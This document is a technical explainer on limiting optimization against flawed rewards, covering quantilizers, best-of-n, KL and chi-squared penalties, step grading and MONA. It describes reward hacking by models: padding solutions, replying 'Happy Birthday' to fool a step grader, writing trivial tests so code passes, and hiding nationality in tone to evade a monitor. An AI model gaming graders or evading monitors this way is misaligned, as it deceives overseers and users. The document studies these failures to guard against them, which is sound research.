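Nobody can rank every possible response, so in practice a developer would draw *N* responses, rank them, and pick one at random from the top *k*. A response *a* with probability *D*(*a*) of being drawn each time appears *N* × *D*(*a*) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/*k* chance of being picked. The procedure therefore makes no response more than *N*/*k* times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-*n* is the case where *N* is *n* and *k* is 1, so its cap is *n*.

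For gaming as a whole, best-of-*n* does slightly better than that. It can return a cheat only if at least one of the *n* responses is a cheat, which has probability

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ

where p₀ is the starting rate. From 0.09%, best-of-55 games at most 4.8% of the time. Wahi gives an upper bound on its KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.03 nats for 55 responses. A model with no limit except those 3.03 nats could game about 53% of the time.

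Best-of-*n* is simpler than a quantilizer with the same cap, but the responses it selects score slightly lower. With 55 draws, the selected response is on average at the 98.2nd percentile of the model's responses by score, compared with the 99.1st for the quantilizer. Both methods require the developer to generate dozens of responses for each one used.

### If the trusted distribution were human

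If the trusted distribution were the actual conduct of accountable people doing the same work, the quantilizer would game only in ways that people do, and at most 1/*q* times as often. This is closer to a formal guarantee that gaming stays within the human range than any of the other three limits can offer.

Only a *q* of 1, which is plain imitation, guarantees that gaming is no more common than in people. Serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's classrooms each year and produced unusually large test-score gains. A school district that copied the methods of a random classroom from the top 10% by gains could be copying a cheat 40–50% of the time. Quantilizing therefore works best against kinds of gaming that people hardly ever attempt.

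Developers don't have such a distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and the obvious substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Such a model may give some probability to things no person would do, like the imitation bookkeeper that deletes an unfamiliar ledger one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1.8% could raise that to 5.6%, and a KL budget of 6.9 nats would allow the deletion every time. The cap therefore limits the damage from a flawed imitator but doesn't correct its flaws.

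Both methods can carry over gaming from the base model. In the Countdown experiments, about 1.2% of the worked examples that passed the test were cheats. If a base model gamed at that rate, best-of-55 could game 49% of the time, and a quantilizer would need a *q* of at least 24% to keep gaming under a 5% ceiling.

Wahi calculates a more extreme example, which shows that a cap on amplification doesn't help when the bad behaviour is already common. There are five possible answers, and a flawed scorer gives its top mark to a worthless one that the model already gives half the time. Picking the higher-scoring of two responses raises that answer's share to 75% and lowers average true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

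### Several choices in a row

Some harms require a sequence of actions. To fake a result, an agent might have to delete a failing test, edit the log and write a false report. If the trusted model takes each step 1% of the time, independently, it takes all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with a *q* of 10% at each step could take each one 10% of the time, and all three once in a thousand attempts, so a tenfold cap on each step allows a thousandfold increase in the full sequence. According to MIRI, Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

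This problem affects only harms that depend on a combination of steps. If an agent makes a hundred separate decisions and each cheat does its own small amount of damage, tenfold amplification at every decision still multiplies the total damage by at most ten.

The developer could instead quantilize over whole attempts, by having the trusted model complete the task many times and choosing one attempt. That restores the original cap, but it requires a sandbox in which the discarded attempts do no harm. Without one, the developer would have to divide the cap among the steps. Dividing a cap of 55 evenly over 100 steps gives a *q* of about 96% at each step. The agent could then avoid only the worst 4% of its options at each step, which is very close to imitation.

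### The cap limits good work too

The proof applies to brilliant solutions as well as cheats, so a quantilizer can't make a good response more than 1/*q* times as likely. The table shows the highest possible success rates on a problem when the scorer ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

| How often the base model solves the problem | Quantilizer with *q* = 1.8% | Best-of-55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
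| 5% | 100% | 94% |
| 1% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.56% | 0.55% |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this kind of limit to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and doubts that the benefits would justify the loss. The table suggests that the loss depends on the problem. A quantilizer can be nearly as good as an unrestricted search on problems that the base model solves one time in twenty, but is almost useless on those it solves one time in ten thousand.

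Reinforcement learning can do better on the hardest problems, because repeated updates can make a rare solution routine, but they can do the same for a rare cheat. It also moves models much further than the 4.0 nats that a cap of 55 allows. Some of that distance is probably unnecessary, since best-of-*n* reaches similar quality with much less KL, but some of it may be needed.

### Quantilizers in small games

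*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that sometimes see a false reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A maximizer would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilizing agent first looks for many ways to get a high reading, then picks one at random. Its average reward is within about 0.06 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, if high rewards are common, the agent can stay wherever it chooses, and at most 0.1% of situations give false readings.

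Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one, two or four others gave a true reward of 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false square and earned a true reward of 0.03 or less. Quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four good squares, depending on how high an observed reward they required, but between 0.05 and 0.38 with only one.

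With four good squares, the average reward was close to the 0.72 expected from a random choice among five attractive squares, four of them worth 0.9. With one good square, a random choice would average 0.45 whichever threshold the agent used, so something else must have lowered the rewards in those runs. Rewards also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that happened to pick the false square stayed there.

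This agent counted every square equally and had no trusted distribution, which makes it vulnerable when many plans lead to the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that there may be many such routes, so an agent that picks at random among high-scoring plans could reach the shower by any of a hundred paths. A quantilizer with a trusted distribution avoids this, provided the hundred paths together have low probability under that distribution. Everitt and colleagues considered their general version too demanding of data, memory and computation for practical use.

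Carey used human demonstrations. In each of three computer games, the agent received a proxy reward that differed from the real goal:

- In Mountain Car, the goal was to finish quickly, but the agent earned reward for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged figure had to hop forward without falling over, but it earned reward for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the agent earned the normal game score, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

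Carey trained quantilizers, networks that imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, and compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy. Reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal each time. In Hopper, the strictest quantilizer, with a *q* of 1%, also clearly beat plain imitation, while less strict ones made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

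In theory, pinball should have suited the quantilizer best, because it was the only one of the three cases where the quantilizer's guarantee applied. The disappointing result may be due to a shortage of examples. A *q* of 1% leaves about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper demonstrations but only about four of the 380 pinball games. The networks also only approximated the behaviour they imitated, so the cap didn't strictly hold.

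### When imitation is the better choice

Carey's theory explains another way a quantilizer can do worse than imitation: the cap limits how much harmful behaviour can grow, but doesn't stop valuable behaviour from disappearing. If half of a school's teachers spend time helping distressed pupils, and this slightly lowers test scores, a quantilizer that ranks teachers by those scores could drop all of them without breaking its guarantee. Carey proves that a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance when the proxy may overestimate quality but can underestimate it by only a limited amount. If there is no limit on the underestimate, imitation or outright optimization has the better guarantee.

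*When to use quantilization* recommends quantilizing when there are fairly common actions that are much better than average, and imitation otherwise. A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the harm. Suppose honest scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the trusted distribution does an average harm of *k* per response on the same scale. The worst-case result of quantilizing is then

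(1 − q/2) − k/q

The first part is the average score and the second is the largest possible harm. The best *q* is √(2k). If 0.09% of responses are cheats and each causes a harm of 1, *k* is 0.0009 and the best *q* is 4.2%. If each cheat causes ten times as much harm, the best *q* is 13%. If each causes a thousand times as much, the formula gives a *q* above 1, so the developer should just imitate.

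### How many samples are too many

For language models, the closest evidence comes from best-of-*n* sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares its weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The more responses a developer draws, the more likely it is that the highest score is an overestimate.

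Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile on the proxy score, except that the very highest-scoring responses come from cheating and have a true quality of zero. The table gives the average true quality of the response that best-of-*n* returns.

| Responses drawn | If the top 5% are cheats | If the top 0.09% are cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 33 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
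| 55 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Quality peaks at four draws in one case and at 33 in the other. A developer who knows the proxy score but not the share of cheats cannot tell which case applies.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that average quality under best-of-*n* either moves steadily in one direction as *n* grows or turns around exactly once. They state this for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, but the result also requires that quality turn around at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose responses are worth 1 below the 74th percentile of proxy score, 0 from there to the 99.7th, 1 from there to the 99.997th, and 0 above that. Average quality is then 0.74 with one draw, 0.08 with 10, 0.92 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 100,000, so it turns around twice, though real scorers may rarely be this erratic.

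Their tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy scores and true quality scores, and calculates the number of draws at which true quality peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A λ of zero makes the choice random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-*n*. The cap of *n* on amplification applies for any λ.

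In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the top 5%. Once *n* reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gaming set in, tuning kept true quality near its peak. When the proxy disagreed with true quality from the start, using the reference model alone was best.

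HedgeTune needs true quality scores only once, for calibration. If the judge who supplies them misses the same cheats as the proxy, the calculated peak will be too high. Early stopping has the same weakness, as does setting *n* from the base model's gaming rate if reviewers fail to recognize some of the cheats.

### Training with something close to a cap

Sampling dozens of responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to train a model to behave like a quantilizer. A proponent of risk-averse AI calls this an open problem in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The experiments by Everitt and by Carey used small games, which leaves a big gap between the theory of quantilizers and how developers train language models.

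A chi-squared penalty limits amplification in a similar way to a quantilizer and can be used in training. Chi-squared divergence is the average amplification of a model's responses, minus 1. Because it averages the amplification itself instead of its logarithm, it penalizes very large increases far more heavily than a KL penalty does. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1.8% has a chi-squared divergence of 54.6. If a chi-squared budget of that size were the only limit, a model that started out gaming 0.09% of the time could game at most 22% of the time, compared with 66% under the matching KL budget and 5% under the quantilizer itself. To guarantee 5%, the chi-squared budget would have to be about 2.7.

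Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about true quality for this kind of limit. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the starting behaviour. Measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This is demanding when selection is strict. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, picking from the top 1.8% raises the proxy by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.94. Picking from the top half requires a correlation of just 0.60.

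Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents with KL and chi-squared penalties. In their language model experiment, they used the score from a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The last two scores are too close to show which penalty works better, since repeated runs with the KL penalty varied by 0.27. Both scores also come from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward for that type of penalty.

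What the penalty measured made a much larger difference. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent chose insulin doses, and its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalizing unusual doses did not improve on the starting behaviour, because slightly low doses looked normal one at a time but together took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual combinations of glucose level and dose improved the true score from −72.6 to −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that makes many choices in a row.

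A developer might also be able to train with a cap by replacing each proxy score with its percentile among the reference model's own responses, from 0 to 1, and then using an ordinary KL penalty of weight β. The exact solution can't make any response more than about 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference model, so a weight of 0.018 would have nearly the same cap as a quantilizer with a *q* of 1.8%. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson method comes close to this solution by drawing a random number of responses and keeping the best. For percentile scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Whether reinforcement learning would stay within the cap is uncertain, because training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others.

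## Grading the steps of mathematical reasoning under light and heavy optimization

Researchers have graded mathematical solutions by their answers and by their steps. They have used these grades to choose among finished solutions, which is fairly light optimization, and to train models over many updates, which is much heavier. Step grading worked well for choosing solutions but often failed badly in training.

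### Similar answers, fewer faulty solutions

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade school math word problems. One was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the other was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then answered by majority vote over 96 attempts.

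The outcome-trained version and the imitator had similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when people read the solutions with correct answers, they found a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained version's and 11.4% of the imitator's. One faulty solution reached the right answer by doubling six face masks a day to cover two days, but the reason it gave for doubling was that "there are 2 days in a day".

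The rates of faulty solutions are rough because raters often disagreed. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters objected, the rate is 4.8% for the imitator and 7.9% for the other model. If one objection is enough, the rates are 18.0% and 31.7%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders. The outcome grader learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the step grader learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. They then trained the imitator further against each grader and used the same grader to choose its final answers. The two graders did about equally well, with faulty solutions falling to 3.4% with the outcome grader and 3.8% with the step grader.

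The outcome grader seems to have learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time, perhaps because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect, rewarding a grader only for judging the final outcome correctly and getting better step checking as a by-product. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. A school's test scores, by contrast, can rise without good teaching, so a grader trained on those scores would be less likely to learn to judge the lessons.

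Their training also optimized only lightly against the step grader. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the solution continued from there for at most 15 steps. This turned out to matter because the program compared each step only with alternatives at the same point, so making a solution longer couldn't raise its total score.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

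OpenAI researchers found a clearer advantage for step grading on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a grader on them. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, and the grader picked one solution per problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome grader did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step grader's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

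On newer exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step grader's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two large graders were trained on different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison a bit unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Step labels gave better results at every quantity of data they tried. The labels came from the large step grader instead of people, so this result depends on that grader being mostly right.

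On the easiest problems, the outcome grader's choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions rose, an early sign of gaming that the winner's curse would predict. The step grader's choices did not get worse.

Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either grader. They only selected from its output. As with any best-of-*n* method, selection from 1,860 solutions can make a given solution at most 1,860 times as likely, and its KL divergence from the original model is at most about 6.5 nats. An exploit that appears once in a million solutions would be selected no more than 0.2% of the time. Selection on this scale can still find rare correct solutions. The model solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, but 1,860 attempts have about an 84% chance of including at least one success, and the grader did pick out a correct solution.

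The step grader had weaknesses that a model trained on its scores could have learned to exploit. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the goal is to find the probability that the bags match at the end. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, and the grader missed the error. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received. Such a mistake affects only one problem when the grader is used to select solutions, but in training, each reward for a plausible miscount makes the model more likely to produce others.

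Lightman and colleagues wrote that step grading had a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Their evidence supports this for selection.

### Training against a step grader

Later researchers had problems when they trained models against step graders. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports severe gaming, in which a model could earn a very high total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Adding up these differences cancels all but the first and last scores, so extra steps no longer raise the total. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which models added many correct but useless steps, or wrote extremely few, without getting more answers right.

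The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step graders while developing its reasoning model and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates everything else.

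DeepSeek agreed that step graders are good at ranking finished solutions, and added that its own failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work. But its main experiment ran for 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, or more than five million in total. A flaw that would rarely matter among 1,860 solutions has far more opportunity to spread in a run that long. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek relied on exact checks of the answer instead.

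The company did use a learned reward for general helpfulness, but capped its use at the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead the model to game the reward.

### Adding up steps or taking the weakest

How a program combines the step scores can matter as much as how good the scores are. Suppose a grader scores each step by estimating the probability that it is correct. An honest solution has four steps, and the third is difficult, so the grader is less sure of it. A step that restates the problem is always safe and scores 0.95.

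| Response | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.39 | 0.6 |
| Same solution with six restatements | the same, plus six of 0.95 | 8.9 | 0.29 | 0.6 |
| Wrong solution with ten restatements | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, plus ten of 0.95 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the sum, padding nearly triples the honest solution's reward, and a padded wrong solution scores higher than the honest solution with or without padding. Padding doesn't change the minimum and slightly lowers the product. But under either of these, a response can get the best score by not attempting the problem.

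When Lightman and colleagues chose among finished solutions, ranking them by the product of their step scores or by the minimum gave nearly the same accuracy, 78.2% and 77.6%. A model that has never trained against the grader mostly produces real attempts at the problem, so neither weakness has much effect.

The choice of formula had large effects in training. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on the labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. When the grader picked from 1,024 solutions by another model, it was right on 62.6% of competition problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. They then trained a maths model of the same size against the grader, using the usual method of adding up step scores. Training collapsed at step 25, after only about 13,000 responses. By step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematics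 benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to how summing the scores assigns credit to each step. In one response, the first three steps only planned, and the grader scored them well. Several of the next six steps contained errors and scored badly. Summing made the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve, and it learned to plan without solving anything. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this.

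Their remedy, PURE, scores a response by its weakest step. Every step up to that one gets that lowest score as its reward, and later steps get nothing. Training with the same grader then stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the model's best average was 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on exact answer checks alone. It also reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

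PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, so padding can still raise a solution's score. At the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the honest solution in the table would score 0.65. Adding six restatements would raise that to 0.69, and adding a hundred would raise it to 0.86.

Their models first found an easier exploit, which was to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Around step 270, these replies raised the grader's scores while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The grader reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening can score well even if no solution follows. Models gamed the grader in every run that relied on it alone.

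Capping training at 200 steps would have avoided this particular exploit. Cheng and colleagues in effect stopped early, since they took their benchmark figures from the best version of the model saved during each run.

Mixing in exact answers for 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one competition test, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were about 46% with the exact answers and 45% without them, so stability is the better reason to include them. Bad work can still pass a check against exact answers. In a run that gave step scores double weight, long, repetitive responses with correct final answers began to pass the check at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365.

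### Step grading that worked in 2026

One recent experiment got step-graded training to succeed by making the grades unusually accurate. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a single problem from a 2025 competition. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*, each from −100 to 100, for which

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

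The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both count the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

If a model almost never reaches the correct answer, 117, checking only the final answer gives it almost no reward to learn from. Clay and colleagues had another model look for five known parts of a correct solution and give partial credit for each. An exactly correct answer overrode the step score, and responses that went in loops lost points. With this dense and accurate reward, training could teach behaviour that the original model hardly ever produced.

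Padding probably gains a model little when partial credit goes to a fixed list of results, since restating the problem isn't on the list. But somebody had to solve the problem first and list those results. Clay and colleagues call the setup idealized, and we can learn little from it about training on thousands of varied problems, where a grader has to judge steps that nobody listed in advance.

Developers may sometimes be able to replace the learned grader with a program. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step graders inherit flaws from imperfect labels and that models trained directly on their scores can exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes using software to check each step against a declared specification, which might require a certain type of output. Persuasive wording is unlikely to affect such a check, but a check of the type alone would still accept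 a wrong number.

### Padding in models and ritual in people

Padded reasoning looks much like process accountability that has become ritual. A model fills its solution with restatements that no grader marks wrong, much as an analyst fills a report with procedural checks that no reviewer could object to. Both evaluators reward safe steps whether or not they are useful.

The analyst probably wants to look defensible, but a model can pad its reasoning without that motive. Lightman and colleagues saw something similar result from people's step-by-step approval alone, before any training against a grader. In an early phase of their labelling, people judged alternative next steps, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Many solutions got stuck making one reasonable remark after another, with very little progress.

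Because of this difference, a manager who wants fewer empty procedures has to change what employees fear or expect, whereas Cheng and colleagues stopped their model from planning without solving by changing a formula. They kept the same grader and labels. The exploits that followed were also less human. An employee might submit a padded report, but hardly anyone would try to get full marks on a mathematics question by answering "Happy Birthday", as the model did.

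### Limiting what training optimizes

The four limits in this comparison of people and models restrict how strongly training or selection pursues a reward, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts what it pursues. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that happens afterwards, so it can teach a model to set up a later cheat. MONA rewards an action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful it will be. Ought's proposed business adviser, which imitates decisions that look good in foresight, uses much the same idea.

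In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. One problem was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If the model writes ten tests in which the right answer is always "true", every test is correct, but a program that always returns "true" passes them all.

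The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the grade for the code. If thorough tests would let the code pass 60% of the time, the rewards for the test-writing step are:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All "true" | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests, while MONA neither favours nor penalizes them. In the experiment, ordinarily trained models learned to write easy tests and did badly on a separate, high-quality set of tests. MONA-trained models scored lower on their own tests but higher on the separate set. Farquhar and colleagues used the same grades for both methods, and no grader had to notice the cheat.

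A second experiment shows why grading steps isn't enough. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

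The overseer must base approval on foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals came back. In terms of accountability, the method works only if the overseer judges the process and ignores the result.

Farquhar and colleagues criticize KL penalties, early stopping and quantilizers partly because they are hard to set. MONA avoids those settings but needs an overseer with good foresight, and developers must decide how much a model may do in a single step. MONA would also struggle to produce a move like AlphaGo's 37th, because experts did not see that move's value in advance.

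MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs. A model could also learn to write steps that merely persuade the overseer, and if a reply of "Thank you." fooled a step grader, it would earn its reward immediately. Since MONA doesn't limit how strongly training optimizes each step's reward, developers could combine it with a KL penalty or a step cap.

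The evidence for MONA comes from small tasks. Both language model experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the coding task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In early 2025, they thought existing systems probably didn't need MONA and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

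## What limited optimization costs in capability: reasoning models

Models trained against learned step graders often collapsed within a few hundred updates, but DeepSeek could train for thousands because it checked answers exactly. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. A limit tight enough to constrain this training would have given up part of that gain. How much capability a limit sacrifices depends on how tight it is and, perhaps even more, on how good the reward is.

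### What a step cap gives up

*DeepSeek-R1* gives exact AIME scores only for the start and end of R1-Zero's training. If the score had risen steadily between them, it would have gained about 6 points per 1,000 updates, and a cap at 5,000 updates would have lowered the final score by about 32 points. Training usually improves a model fastest at first, so the actual drop would probably have been smaller. But the score jumped after update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on response length. A cap before then would have missed that jump unless DeepSeek had raised the length limit sooner.

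Capping R1-Zero's training early would have lowered its accuracy most on hard problems. On a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, it quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, it improved from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. Some behaviors also appeared late. The word "wait", often a sign that the model was rechecking its work, hardly ever appeared in the first 4,000 updates and became common only after about 8,000.

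Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give enough detail to estimate the cost of a cap more precisely. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 7,400 updates, without a KL penalty. This took 100,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They described its progress with the curve

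share of the eventual gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. When they fitted the curve to the first half of the run, it predicted the second half well. In this run, C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours, B was 1.70, and the share of problems solved levelled off at 64.5%. The table shows what caps at different points would have given up. Its step numbers assume that every update took the same compute, and its last column assumes that the model started at zero, so the true losses would be smaller.

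| GPU-hours at the cap | Approximate step | Share of the eventual gain | Most it could cost, compared with the full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,250 | 460 | 28% | 45 points |
| 12,500 | 925 | 56% | 27 points |
| 25,000 | 1,850 | 80% | 11 points |
| 50,000 | 3,700 | 93% | 3 points |
| 100,000 | 7,400 | 98% | 0 |

Stopping halfway would have cost very little, but stopping after a few hundred updates would have given up most of the gain.

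Many runs end before their returns diminish this much. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), returns usually level off so late that most developers run out of compute first. A simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, also fits the data very well. The two formulas roughly agree in the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve, where one doubling adds 28% of the eventual gain and the next adds 25%. The next two doublings add only 13% and 5%. A cap therefore sacrifices little capability only if the run was already approaching its ceiling.

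A developer who plans to stop early can lose less capability by training with smaller batches of responses. Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches learned faster at first but reached a lower ceiling. With their standard batch size, the fitted curve has a ceiling of 61% and reaches 95% of its eventual gain by 12,500 GPU-hours. Stopping there would lose about 5 points compared with the full large-batch run, instead of up to 27. But smaller batches also mean more updates per GPU-hour, so this recipe reduces compute much more than it limits optimization.

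Preventing gaming in the LeetCode experiments would have required a far tighter cap than any in the table. Gaming took over after roughly 20,000 to 26,000 responses. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced that many in about its first 50 updates, less than 1% of the total. No one has reported a comparable loophole in R1-Zero's answer checks, so it didn't need such a tight cap. A developer who imposed one on every run as a precaution would give up nearly everything that long training can add.

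### What a KL limit costs

The two-outcome formula for the limit on gaming also gives the limit on a model's success rate. The next table shows the limits on R1-Zero's score, which starts at 15.6%, and the limits on gaming for a model that games its tests 0.09% of the time before training.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible AIME score | Highest possible gaming rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 38% | 5% |
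| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 1 | 79% | 22% |
| 2 | 100% | 38% |

R1-Zero's full improvement required at least 0.96 nats. With a budget of 0.15 nats, it would have scored almost 40 points lower, even if training had used the whole budget to get more answers right.

Real training uses far more than the minimum, partly because divergence adds up over tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If a solution is 10,000 tokens long and each token adds 0.01 nats on average, the total is 100 nats. A penalty weight of 0.01 then subtracts 1 point from the reward, as much as a correct answer adds. A 500-token solution would lose only 0.05 points. A penalty on total divergence can therefore discourage long reasoning, which is part of how R1-Zero improved.

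*DeepSeek-R1* makes this criticism of an older training method, which sums the penalty over tokens. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, normally averages the penalty over the tokens in a response. This removes the penalty for length, but it also lets a long response diverge much further in total for the same penalty. The average is therefore a poor guide to the limit on gaming, which depends on the total divergence.

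A fixed reference model limits capability more as training continues. If the model has learned to check its work, each check still adds to the penalty as a departure from the reference. Meanwhile, the remaining improvements tend to get smaller. Training stops favoring further improvement once another nat of divergence would raise the average reward by less than the penalty weight β.

Developers have dealt with this in two ways. DeepSeek kept a penalty with a weight of 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 updates. In theory, 26 rounds of this have the same effect as a single penalty with a weight of about 0.00004, which would hardly restrain gaming. ProRL, another recipe from 2025, also combined a KL penalty with resets of the reference model. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 updates, and it rivalled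 larger models on some benchmarks.

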